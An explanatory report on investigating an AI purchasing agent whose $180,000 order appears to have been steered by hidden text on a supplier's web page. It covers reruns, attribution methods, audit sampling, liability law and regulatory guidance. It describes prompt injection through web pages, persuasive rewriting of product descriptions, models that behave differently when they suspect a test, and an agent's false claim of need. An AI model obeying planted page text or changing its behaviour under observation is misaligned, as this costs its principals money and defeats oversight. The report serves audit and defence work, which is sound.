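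*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows the value of such a control. In this synthetic test, a model chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after neutral questions and in 70% after targeted ones. The rate was again 40% in a third version that mentioned the platform's commercial incentive but did not target the questions, so mentioning the incentive alone did not explain the increase. Because every version used the same 40 cases, the choices could also be compared case by case. Targeted questions made 12 choices worse, improved none and left 28 unchanged.

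### When causes act together

The hidden text may have masked an effect of the delivery date. If the text was enough to decide most runs, changing the dates would make little difference while the text was there, much as removing one of Louis's reasons would not have stopped him. The investigator should therefore run a fourth version that both removes the text and changes the dates.

If the agent then chose the expensive supplier in only 3 of 50 runs, the date would have accounted for many of the 12 choices that remained without the text. The difference in rates would be 0.18 (interval about 0.04 to 0.32). If the agent still chose that supplier about 12 times, the investigator would have to look for another cause, such as the order in which the agent read the quotes.

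Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent that read 30 documents could have been influenced by any of 435 pairs of them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) also notes that many deployed agents produce long histories and use closed models that outsiders can reach only through an API. The investigator has to start with the inputs that bear on the stated purpose and those that someone could have used to manipulate the agent.

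Sometimes the investigator also needs to know at which step the agent committed to an action. Shah's method keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the agent redo one step and everything after it, and measures how often the bad result disappears. An irrelevant early step can look important because redoing it also gives the agent another chance at the decisive step. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. In a customer-service example, the method identifies the step where the agent decided to give a refund, rather than the later step where it issued the money.

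Suppose the order happens only if the agent believes the page and skips its usual comparison of quotes. Correcting either mistake prevents the order, so each one looks fully responsible and the two effects add up to about 200%. If the agent usually avoids the other mistake in reruns, the order rarely happens whether or not the first is corrected, so each one can instead look irrelevant.

Shah uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit, to solve this. It adds the mistakes one at a time, in every order, and averages what each one contributes. The first mistake added contributes nothing and the second contributes everything, so each gets half. In an artificial case with two planted causes, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third step about zero. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases where the right answer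 was known in advance.

### Other influences on a buying agent

The order of the quotes is worth checking because position can strongly affect what an agent buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models shop in a mock online store with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels across 500 scenarios for each type of product. All three models in this experiment favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of beating any given competitor by about 3.4. Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

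In another experiment, an AI system rewrote a seller's product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. A seller can influence an agent without any hidden instruction. Deleting the suspicious paragraph from the supplier's page would therefore not remove the effect of persuasive wording in the rest of the page. The experiment used 2025 models, and newer ones may respond differently.

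*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures such influence in money. It varies the price until the agent is equally likely to choose the product with a sales cue and the one without it. Similarly, the investigator could change the expensive supplier's quote in steps to find the price at which the agent chooses that supplier half the time, once with the hidden text and once without it. The difference between the two prices would show how much extra the text can make the firm pay.

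*A Cue's Hidden Price* cites earlier work in which changing a price also changed what a model assumed about unstated facts, including competitors' prices. An agent offered cloud computing for $90,000 might therefore assume that the service was poor. Stating the quality and terms in every version makes such assumptions less likely.

### Retired models and lost inputs

If the provider has retired the model, a rerun on its successor shows only how the successor behaves, and the two can differ. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row in its preview version but the top row in its official release. An investigator who used the newer version to explain an older purchase could blame the wrong influence or rule out the actual one.

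A firm can avoid some of this by rerunning the agent on its largest orders within days, while the model is still available. It could also use an open-weight model and keep a copy. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed seed for its random choices, reproduced its outputs exactly. The investigator would still need many runs with different seeds to find out how the agent tends to behave.

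Missing inputs may matter less if the investigator can narrow down what they contained. Suppose the firm lost one supplier's email but knows that it offered delivery in either October or November. The investigator can rerun the agent with each version. If the hidden text has the same large effect in both, the missing date hardly affects the conclusion about that text. If the firm lost its copy of the supplier's page, the investigator can't settle whether the page influenced the agent unless the supplier or a web archive kept a copy.

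### Agents that recognise a test

A rerun can also mislead if the agent treats it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that detects an evaluation may behave better, or may behave worse because its actions have no real consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that, in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being evaluated.

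It is uncertain how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its trace suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated evaluation, but still followed the operator's instruction to pour a liquid. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

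If the agent in the cloud order chose a cheaper supplier whenever it noticed the test, it noticed in at most 9 of the 50 original runs. Recognition alone could then explain the fall from 41 to 12 only if the agent noticed the test much more often when the hidden text was missing. The investigator can look for signs of this in the traces, though an agent may notice a test without mentioning it.

The opposite error is harder to rule out, since the agent may have followed the text in the test because no real money was at stake. Realistic inputs help, so the test should use saved responses from the real tools. The changed emails could offer 24 September, 28 September and 1 October, because three identical dates might look artificial. The investigator should also compare the reruns with the agent's real purchases.

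### What Michael Coscia's orders revealed

To convict the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, prosecutors had to show that he intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them. They used a long record of his real actions to prove it. A jury convicted him, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), an opinion by Judge Ripple.

For about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia's software placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. In one example from copper futures, it offered five contracts for sale above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices. The apparent demand pushed the price up, and the small offer sold. The software then reversed the process to buy five contracts back more cheaply. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

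| Exchange | Small orders that traded | Large orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% of 6,782 | 0.5% of 24,814 |

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. His overall cancellation rate would have been poor evidence, because the figures in the table imply that about 88% of his orders on the Intercontinental Exchange went unfilled, less than the 98% he gave for others. The pattern appears only when small and large orders are separated. A compliance director at the exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate.

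Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, when part of a large order traded, or when the small orders had traded in full. Coscia replied "That's just how it was programmed" when investigators asked why only the large orders had this protection.

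The last cancellation rule closely matches the counterfactual definitions of intention. The large orders served no further purpose once the small orders had traded, which suggests that they were placed to get the small orders filled. Ripple noted that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but found that the evidence as a whole allowed a rational jury to convict.

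If an AI agent learned its strategy, there may be no one like Park to explain a cancellation rule. An investigator could instead rerun the agent, tell it that its small order has already traded, and check whether it still places the large one. If it rarely does, the large order was probably meant to help the small one trade. Prosecutors would still need to connect that purpose to a person.

A buying agent's records can reveal a similar pattern. The auditor could count how often a cheaper supplier had offered the same delivery date when the agent gave delivery as its reason for paying more. The auditor could also compare suppliers whose pages contain text addressed to buying agents with those whose pages don't. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than reruns because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, suppliers that try to influence agents might also offer faster delivery.

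### How many purchases to sample

Suppose an auditor selects 59 purchases at random from a large number, checks the stated purpose of each and finds none that are false. If 5% of all purchases had a false purpose, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%.

This assumes that the check never misses a false purpose. If it catches only 40% of them, each sampled purchase has only a 2% chance of producing an exception when the true rate is 5%. The chance of a clean sample is then 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. The number of clean items the auditor needs is:

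*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *d* × *r*)

Here *d* is the share of false purposes that the check catches, and *r* is the rate of false purposes the auditor wants to rule out. With *d* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.05, the auditor needs a clean sample of 149. If the auditor stops at 59, a clean sample rules out only rates above about 12%.

A detection rate of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a check that relies on reading. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with falsified coding logs, groups of three people caught 37%. An auditor can estimate the rate for purchases by planting known false purposes among genuine ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

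Even a perfect check of 59 items provides little evidence about rare problems. If 50 purchases in 10,000 have a false purpose, there is about a 74% chance that the sample contains none of them. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.5%, the auditor would need to check 598 items without error and find no false purposes.

### When most flags are wrong

The firm has to screen all 10,000 payments to find the 50 with false purposes. Suppose its software catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 3% of the other payments.

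| | False purpose | Genuine purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | About 299 | About 339 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 9,651 | About 9,661 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct (40 of 339), because genuine purchases are much more common than ones with a false stated purpose. A flag is therefore not proof, but the software is still useful because it cuts the number of payments to check from 10,000 to 339 and misses only 10 false purposes.

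A second check can improve the result if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. At the same error rates, it would keep 32 of the 40 false purposes and about 9 of the 299 genuine ones, so about 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the firm would miss 18 of the 50 false purposes instead of 10. If the second check is the same model reading the same text, it will probably repeat many of the first check's mistakes and improve the result much less. Comparing the supplier's emails with the agent's statement is more likely to catch those mistakes.

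Reruns make more sense near the end of this process. With three versions per payment and 50 runs per version, testing all 339 flagged payments would take about 51,000 runs, compared with about 6,000 for the 41 that remain after the second check.

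## Deciding and reporting when the reason cannot be proved

The reruns suggest that hidden text on the supplier's page steered the $180,000 order, but they do not prove it. The auditor still has to write a report, and the manufacturer has to decide whether its agent should keep buying.

A single verdict on "business purpose" would mislead readers. "No valid purpose" would suggest that nobody had permission to spend the money, although the purchasing manager had signed a mandate, while "valid purpose" would hide that the firm already had enough computing capacity. The auditor can avoid both mistakes by reporting separately on need, authority, choice of supplier and the reason the agent acted on.

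### Four findings on the $180,000 order

Suppose also that the firm's spending limits let the manager commit up to $250,000. The usage figure and the 85% threshold both refer to average use. The existing cloud contract ran to the end of December. The model provider kept the agent's full trace and gave the firm only a summary.

| Question | Finding | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The approved forecast showed no shortage on 10 September | Version 7 of the forecast, which put fourth-quarter use at about 81% of existing capacity | Claim of need contradicted |
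| Authority | The agent had permission to pay this supplier $180,000 | The schedule of spending limits, the manager's mandates, the receipts | Supported |
| Choice of supplier | Both cheaper suppliers gave later delivery dates, but the purchasing policy did not let the agent reject their quotes without a need | Emails that the three suppliers have confirmed, version 2 of the policy, the forecast | Delivery claim supported; compliance with the policy contradicted |
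| Operative reason | The records do not establish why the agent chose this supplier. Reruns point to hidden text on its page and not to the delivery date | The provider's summary, a saved copy of the page, the rerun results | Undecidable |

The auditor should give two verdicts on the choice of supplier because the agent was right about the dates but broke the policy, which also required a need. The manager's mandate did not include that condition, so the order passed every signature check. The auditor should also report this gap, which the firm could close by making its software check the forecast before the agent can use a mandate.

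Some readers will take "undecidable" to mean that the auditor found nothing wrong, so the report should state which way the evidence points and how strongly. Based on the rerun figures, there is still roughly a 29% chance that the agent would have placed the real order without the hidden text. The report should also name the missing record, here the full trace, and add that even the trace might not settle the question.

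The auditor should write that the agent's statement about demand was wrong, not that the agent lied, because misreading the forecast would have produced the same statement.

### Who needs to know

The purchasing manager and the holder of budget line 4410 first need the finding on whether the contract is necessary, because they may still be able to reduce or cancel it. The team that runs the agent needs the finding on policy.

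The firm's security staff should get the saved copy of the supplier's page as soon as the auditor finds the hidden text, without waiting for the report, because the page may be influencing other orders. The staff should also ask the model provider to preserve the trace before its scheduled deletion.

Staff should save the evidence before contacting the supplier, who could remove the text within minutes. The firm's lawyers should see the evidence before anyone accuses the supplier, because an intruder or a marketing contractor could have added the text without the supplier's knowledge.

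The head of internal audit can decide whether the weakness is serious enough to report to the audit committee. If the company is an issuer, its external auditor will probably want to know too. Under AS 2401, an external auditor who finds evidence of possible fraud should tell an appropriate level of management, even if the amount is small, and should report it directly to the audit committee if senior managers are involved.

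### Bathaee's case against intent tests

The manufacturer can act on these findings without knowing the agent's reason. A spoofing case is harder to prosecute because the offence depends on what someone intended when the order was placed.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that opaque AI can defeat legal tests of intent. Courts normally infer intent from what a person did, wrote and said, including the code of a conventional program. But the programmer of a deep neural network supplies data and a goal, and the network develops its own way of reaching that goal, which the programmer may be unable to predict or to work out afterwards. In that case no human intended the particular act, and the law does not recognise any intention in the program. The test can then fail even if the conduct is what lawmakers wanted to stop.

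Bathaee proposes that courts keep the usual tests if a person supervised the system or could understand how it worked, and relax them as the system becomes more autonomous or opaque. A firm that let an agent trade alone would find it harder to escape liability by pointing out that nobody intended the result.

Bathaee's argument is weakened, though not refuted, by the fact that an opaque model can still leave plenty of external evidence. Much of the case against Michael Coscia rested on the pattern of his orders, and investigators can look for similar patterns in an agent's orders or rerun its decisions. But Coscia had asked a programmer to implement his strategy, whereas an investigator who works out what an agent was pursuing may still find no person who shared its aim.

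Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that describing AI as autonomous and unexplainable can misdirect an assessment of liability rules. She sees the main difficulty as the highly distributed conduct of the many people who contribute to the harm. Her subject is tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but her criticism also applies here. In the cloud order, someone gave the agent access to supplier websites, someone else set a limit of $200,000, and nobody built a check against the forecast. An investigator can establish all of that without examining the model's internal workings.

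The sliding scale also has a practical weakness. If supervision brings back the stricter test of intent, a firm has a reason to employ someone to approve everything without checking it. Courts would then have to judge whether the supervision was real.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) addresses a similar problem. AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention might leave the use of AI immune from liability. The paper proposes objective standards, which are familiar in other areas of law. A court can ask whether someone took reasonable care, or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do.

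Ayres and Balkin describe the people who design, deploy and use AI as the real parties in interest, so the program would not be the defendant. In the case of the cloud order, a court would ask whether a reasonable firm would let an agent read untrusted web pages and then commit $180,000 without checking the forecast. Nobody would need to establish whether the hidden text or the delivery date had led to the order.

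US brokers already face a duty of this kind, in addition to the ban on spoofing. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, expects firms to have surveillance reasonably designed to detect manipulative trading. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists several failings, including reviews that do not consider patterns over several days or across customers. FINRA can fault a firm for poor surveillance without proving what any trader intended.

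Objective standards fit crimes less well. If prosecutors could treat a high rate of cancelled orders as spoofing, they would catch honest traders too. Comparing large orders with small ones, as in Coscia's case, would be fairer. But a spoofing conviction implies deceit, and a firm that only failed to monitor its agent has not deceived anyone. Civil penalties seem more appropriate for that failure.

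The standard also leaves open how to divide responsibility among the designer, the deploying firm and the user. A court might find that the manufacturer should have checked the forecast and that the developer should have made the model more resistant to hidden text, but it would still have to decide what share each should pay.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to keep intent in the law. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, which does not require making the system a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, legal status and attribution are separate, so a court could attribute the conduct to a developer or user while reserving personhood for humans and entities designated by law.

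Their approach might suit spoofing better, because a court could consider evidence that an agent persistently pursued a deceptive strategy. But getting that evidence would raise the same difficulties with traces and reruns.

Each of these proposals also works only if someone can be held responsible. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that nonhuman legal persons have worked for two thousand years because each had human officeholders. The authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace the people who ran a corporation or looked after a temple idol's property. An AI agent can act without any such person. Its manufacturer is easy to find, but the operator of an anonymous agent that pays from a cryptocurrency wallet may not be, and an objective standard is of little use against someone the authorities cannot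 locate.

### Making the deploying firm answer for the result

Courts can hold a firm liable for what its software does without finding out why the software did it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$812. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could reach that finding without knowing what had caused the wrong answer.

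Similarly, the manufacturer probably can't escape its contract by showing that the agent misread a forecast. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A supplier that planted hidden text would be in a weaker position, because the manufacturer could argue that the supplier obtained the order by deception.

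This kind of responsibility is easy to enforce because nobody has to reconstruct how a model made its decision. It falls on the firm that chose to use the agent, which is usually also best placed to limit what the agent can do. But a supplier may have tricked the firm even though it was careful. The firm can try to recover the loss from the agent's provider, though a small buyer will seldom have the bargaining power to get a promise to cover such losses into the contract.

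Being responsible for a bill also does not make a firm guilty of wrongdoing. The firm with three couriers, for example, may have to explain its deposits to its bank even if it is not guilty of structuring.

### Drawing a conclusion from missing records

Another option is to hold a missing record against the firm that should have kept it. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, in which a court assumes the lost document would have hurt the party that lost it.

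Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of it. If the party was merely careless, the judge can take lesser measures to repair the harm to the other side. A firm that deletes its agent's log after a lawsuit begins therefore risks much harsher measures than one that loses an hour of entries while moving to new storage.

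The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for people harmed by defective products, including software. If a manufacturer fails to produce evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. Countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It does not cover a company's overpriced order, but it could be a model for a rule that does.

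A calculation shows the danger of applying such a presumption to every missing record. Take the earlier example of 10,000 purchases, 50 of which have a false purpose. Suppose records are missing for 60% of those 50, perhaps because someone hid them, and for 5% of the genuine purchases because of ordinary faults.

| | False purpose | Genuine purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 30 | About 498 | About 528 |
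| Record complete | 20 | About 9,452 | About 9,472 |

Only about 6% of the purchases with missing records have a false purpose (30 of 528). A regulator who presumed a false purpose every time records were missing would be wrong in about 94% of cases. It would be fairer to penalise the record-keeping failure itself and to presume a false purpose only if there is other evidence, such as signs of deliberate deletion.

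The presumption costs honest firms money for storage, backups and staff, and it burdens small firms with weak systems the most. If the law penalises firms for losing records but does not require them to create any, a firm may also decide to record less. The rule therefore has to specify which records firms must create, for example the quotes, the forecast version and the approval for every order above $50,000.

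### Spending caps and approval for new suppliers

A firm can also limit the damage in advance, so that an unknown reason matters less. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the director's limits and blocks anything outside them, whatever the agent's reason.

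A cap works well for payroll because the right total hardly changes from month to month, but purchasing is less regular. The $200,000 limit in the manager's mandate did not stop the cloud order. A $100,000 limit would have stopped it, but also many justified orders, and an agent could stay under that limit by placing two orders of $90,000 each. The firm would do better to cap the total paid to each supplier each month and enforce the cap in the payment software. IMDA likewise recommends system-level limits over written instructions to the agent, especially for higher-risk actions.

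Requiring approval for new suppliers would have held this order for review, because the manufacturer had never bought from this supplier. The reviewer should see the three quotes and the forecast figure, not just the agent's explanation.

The firm does not need to know how often hidden text steers its agent to decide whether this is worthwhile. Suppose a review takes $50 of staff time, a steered order costs $30,000 more than it should, and reviewers stop 40% of such orders. Approval saves money if the share of steered orders among those from new suppliers is larger than:

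50 / (0.4 × 30,000) ≈ 0.42%

That is about one order in 240. If a typical steered order costs only $300 extra, the share would have to exceed 42%, so the firm should probably not review small purchases this way.

Requests for approval take staff time, and IMDA warns that constant requests can also lead to alert fatigue and automation bias. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves every order within four seconds is unlikely to be reading the quotes. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking the reviewer to write a justification, which would also give a later auditor a reason written by a person to examine.

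New suppliers also bear part of the burden because their orders take longer, and a busy purchasing department may tell the agent to use only existing suppliers. The firm would then avoid some tricks but miss some good offers. IMDA separately lists biased vendor selection among the harms that agents can cause, and a rule that favours existing suppliers could add to that bias.

### What regulators expect

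In March 2026, the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *The Future of Agentic AI*. The forum's members are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom. The table compares the paper with FINRA's December 2025 report and the May 2026 version of IMDA's framework.

| | Legal force | Records of actions | Records of reasons | Human approval |
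|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCF | A discussion paper; existing UK law applies to agents | Logs, and traces of which agent did what | The ICO wants organisations to capture the rationale for decisions | Necessary for some decisions about people; payment is one possible checkpoint |
| FINRA | Existing rules apply; the points on agents are suggestions | Prompts, outputs, model version, the agent's actions and decisions | No separate recommendation; a warning that reasoning in many steps can be hard to trace | Firms may wish to consider where to require it |
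| IMDA | Voluntary guidance | Actions, decisions and interactions | The agent's plan and reasoning, for the user to check | Recommended for payments, other irreversible actions and unusual behaviour |

None of these documents requires a firm to prove why its agent acted. The DRCF states that its paper does not indicate current or future policy. FINRA uses phrases such as "may wish to consider". Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

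The ICO, which regulates the use of personal data, comes closest to asking for reasons. It wants people to be able to get an explanation of decisions that affect them. If an agent refused someone a loan, the lender would need a record of how the agent reached that decision. The cloud order is a purchase from a company and probably involves little personal data, so the ICO would have little interest in why the agent chose that supplier.

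The FCA has no requirements specific to AI agents. It expects financial firms to show that they meet its existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to deliver good outcomes for customers. An agent's good intentions therefore don't guarantee that a firm meets the duty, and the firm could meet it without anyone understanding the agent's reasons. Some companies that responded to the DRCF also favoured focusing on outputs and outcomes, because they find it impractical to monitor every step when several agents work together.

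FINRA's approach may still change. In January 2026, a month after its report, it was asking member firms how they approach AI agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). For now, its general rule on supervision requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. A broker does not necessarily break that rule if it cannot explain one of its agent's trades, but it would struggle to show that it was supervising those trades if it had no way of tracking them.

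IMDA asks firms to log an agent's reasoning but warns that the reasoning may not faithfully explain the agent's actions. The two positions are compatible if firms use the log as a lead to investigate, not as proof of why the agent acted.

### Who can obtain the records

A right to records matters most when someone refuses to hand them over. The manufacturer's internal auditors can normally see the firm's own forecasts, emails and purchase logs, but they have no right to records held by the supplier or the model provider unless a contract gives them one.

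An external auditor in the US cannot issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. If a company withholds evidence that matters to its accounts, the auditor can qualify the audit opinion, decline to give one, or resign. Those are strong threats over a major contract, but an order as small as this one would hardly ever justify them. The Companies Act 2006 gives British auditors a right of access to a company's books and lets them require explanations from its officers and employees. It also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor a misleading explanation. Nobody can prosecute a buying agent for that, so the auditor should ask the employee who runs it.

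Regulators have wider powers within their own fields. In an investigation, the SEC can subpoena documents and testimony from anyone who holds relevant evidence, which in principle includes the model's developer. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its member firms and the people who work for them, but not from a developer outside its membership. The FCA can require the firms it authorises to produce documents. IMDA's framework is guidance and creates no power to demand evidence.

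The developer may hold the full trace, the exact version of the model and the means to record its internal activity. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, distinguishes several kinds of opacity that call for different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose information it keeps secret, such as the trace behind the provider's summary. Experts can help with material that is merely complicated, such as a log of 50,000 tool calls. But some systems are opaque by nature, and people may have to accept new forms of explanation for their decisions, accept having no explanation, or not let a machine decide.

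A subpoena could therefore produce the trace for the cloud order and still leave it impossible to determine why the order was placed. It also cannot recover a trace that the provider deleted in October under its ordinary retention schedule. The manufacturer can reduce that risk before the agent's next purchase by negotiating how long the provider keeps traces and who may see them. IMDA advises firms to ask outside providers for logs of tool calls and access history, and to consider another provider or a narrower use of the agent if they cannot get them.
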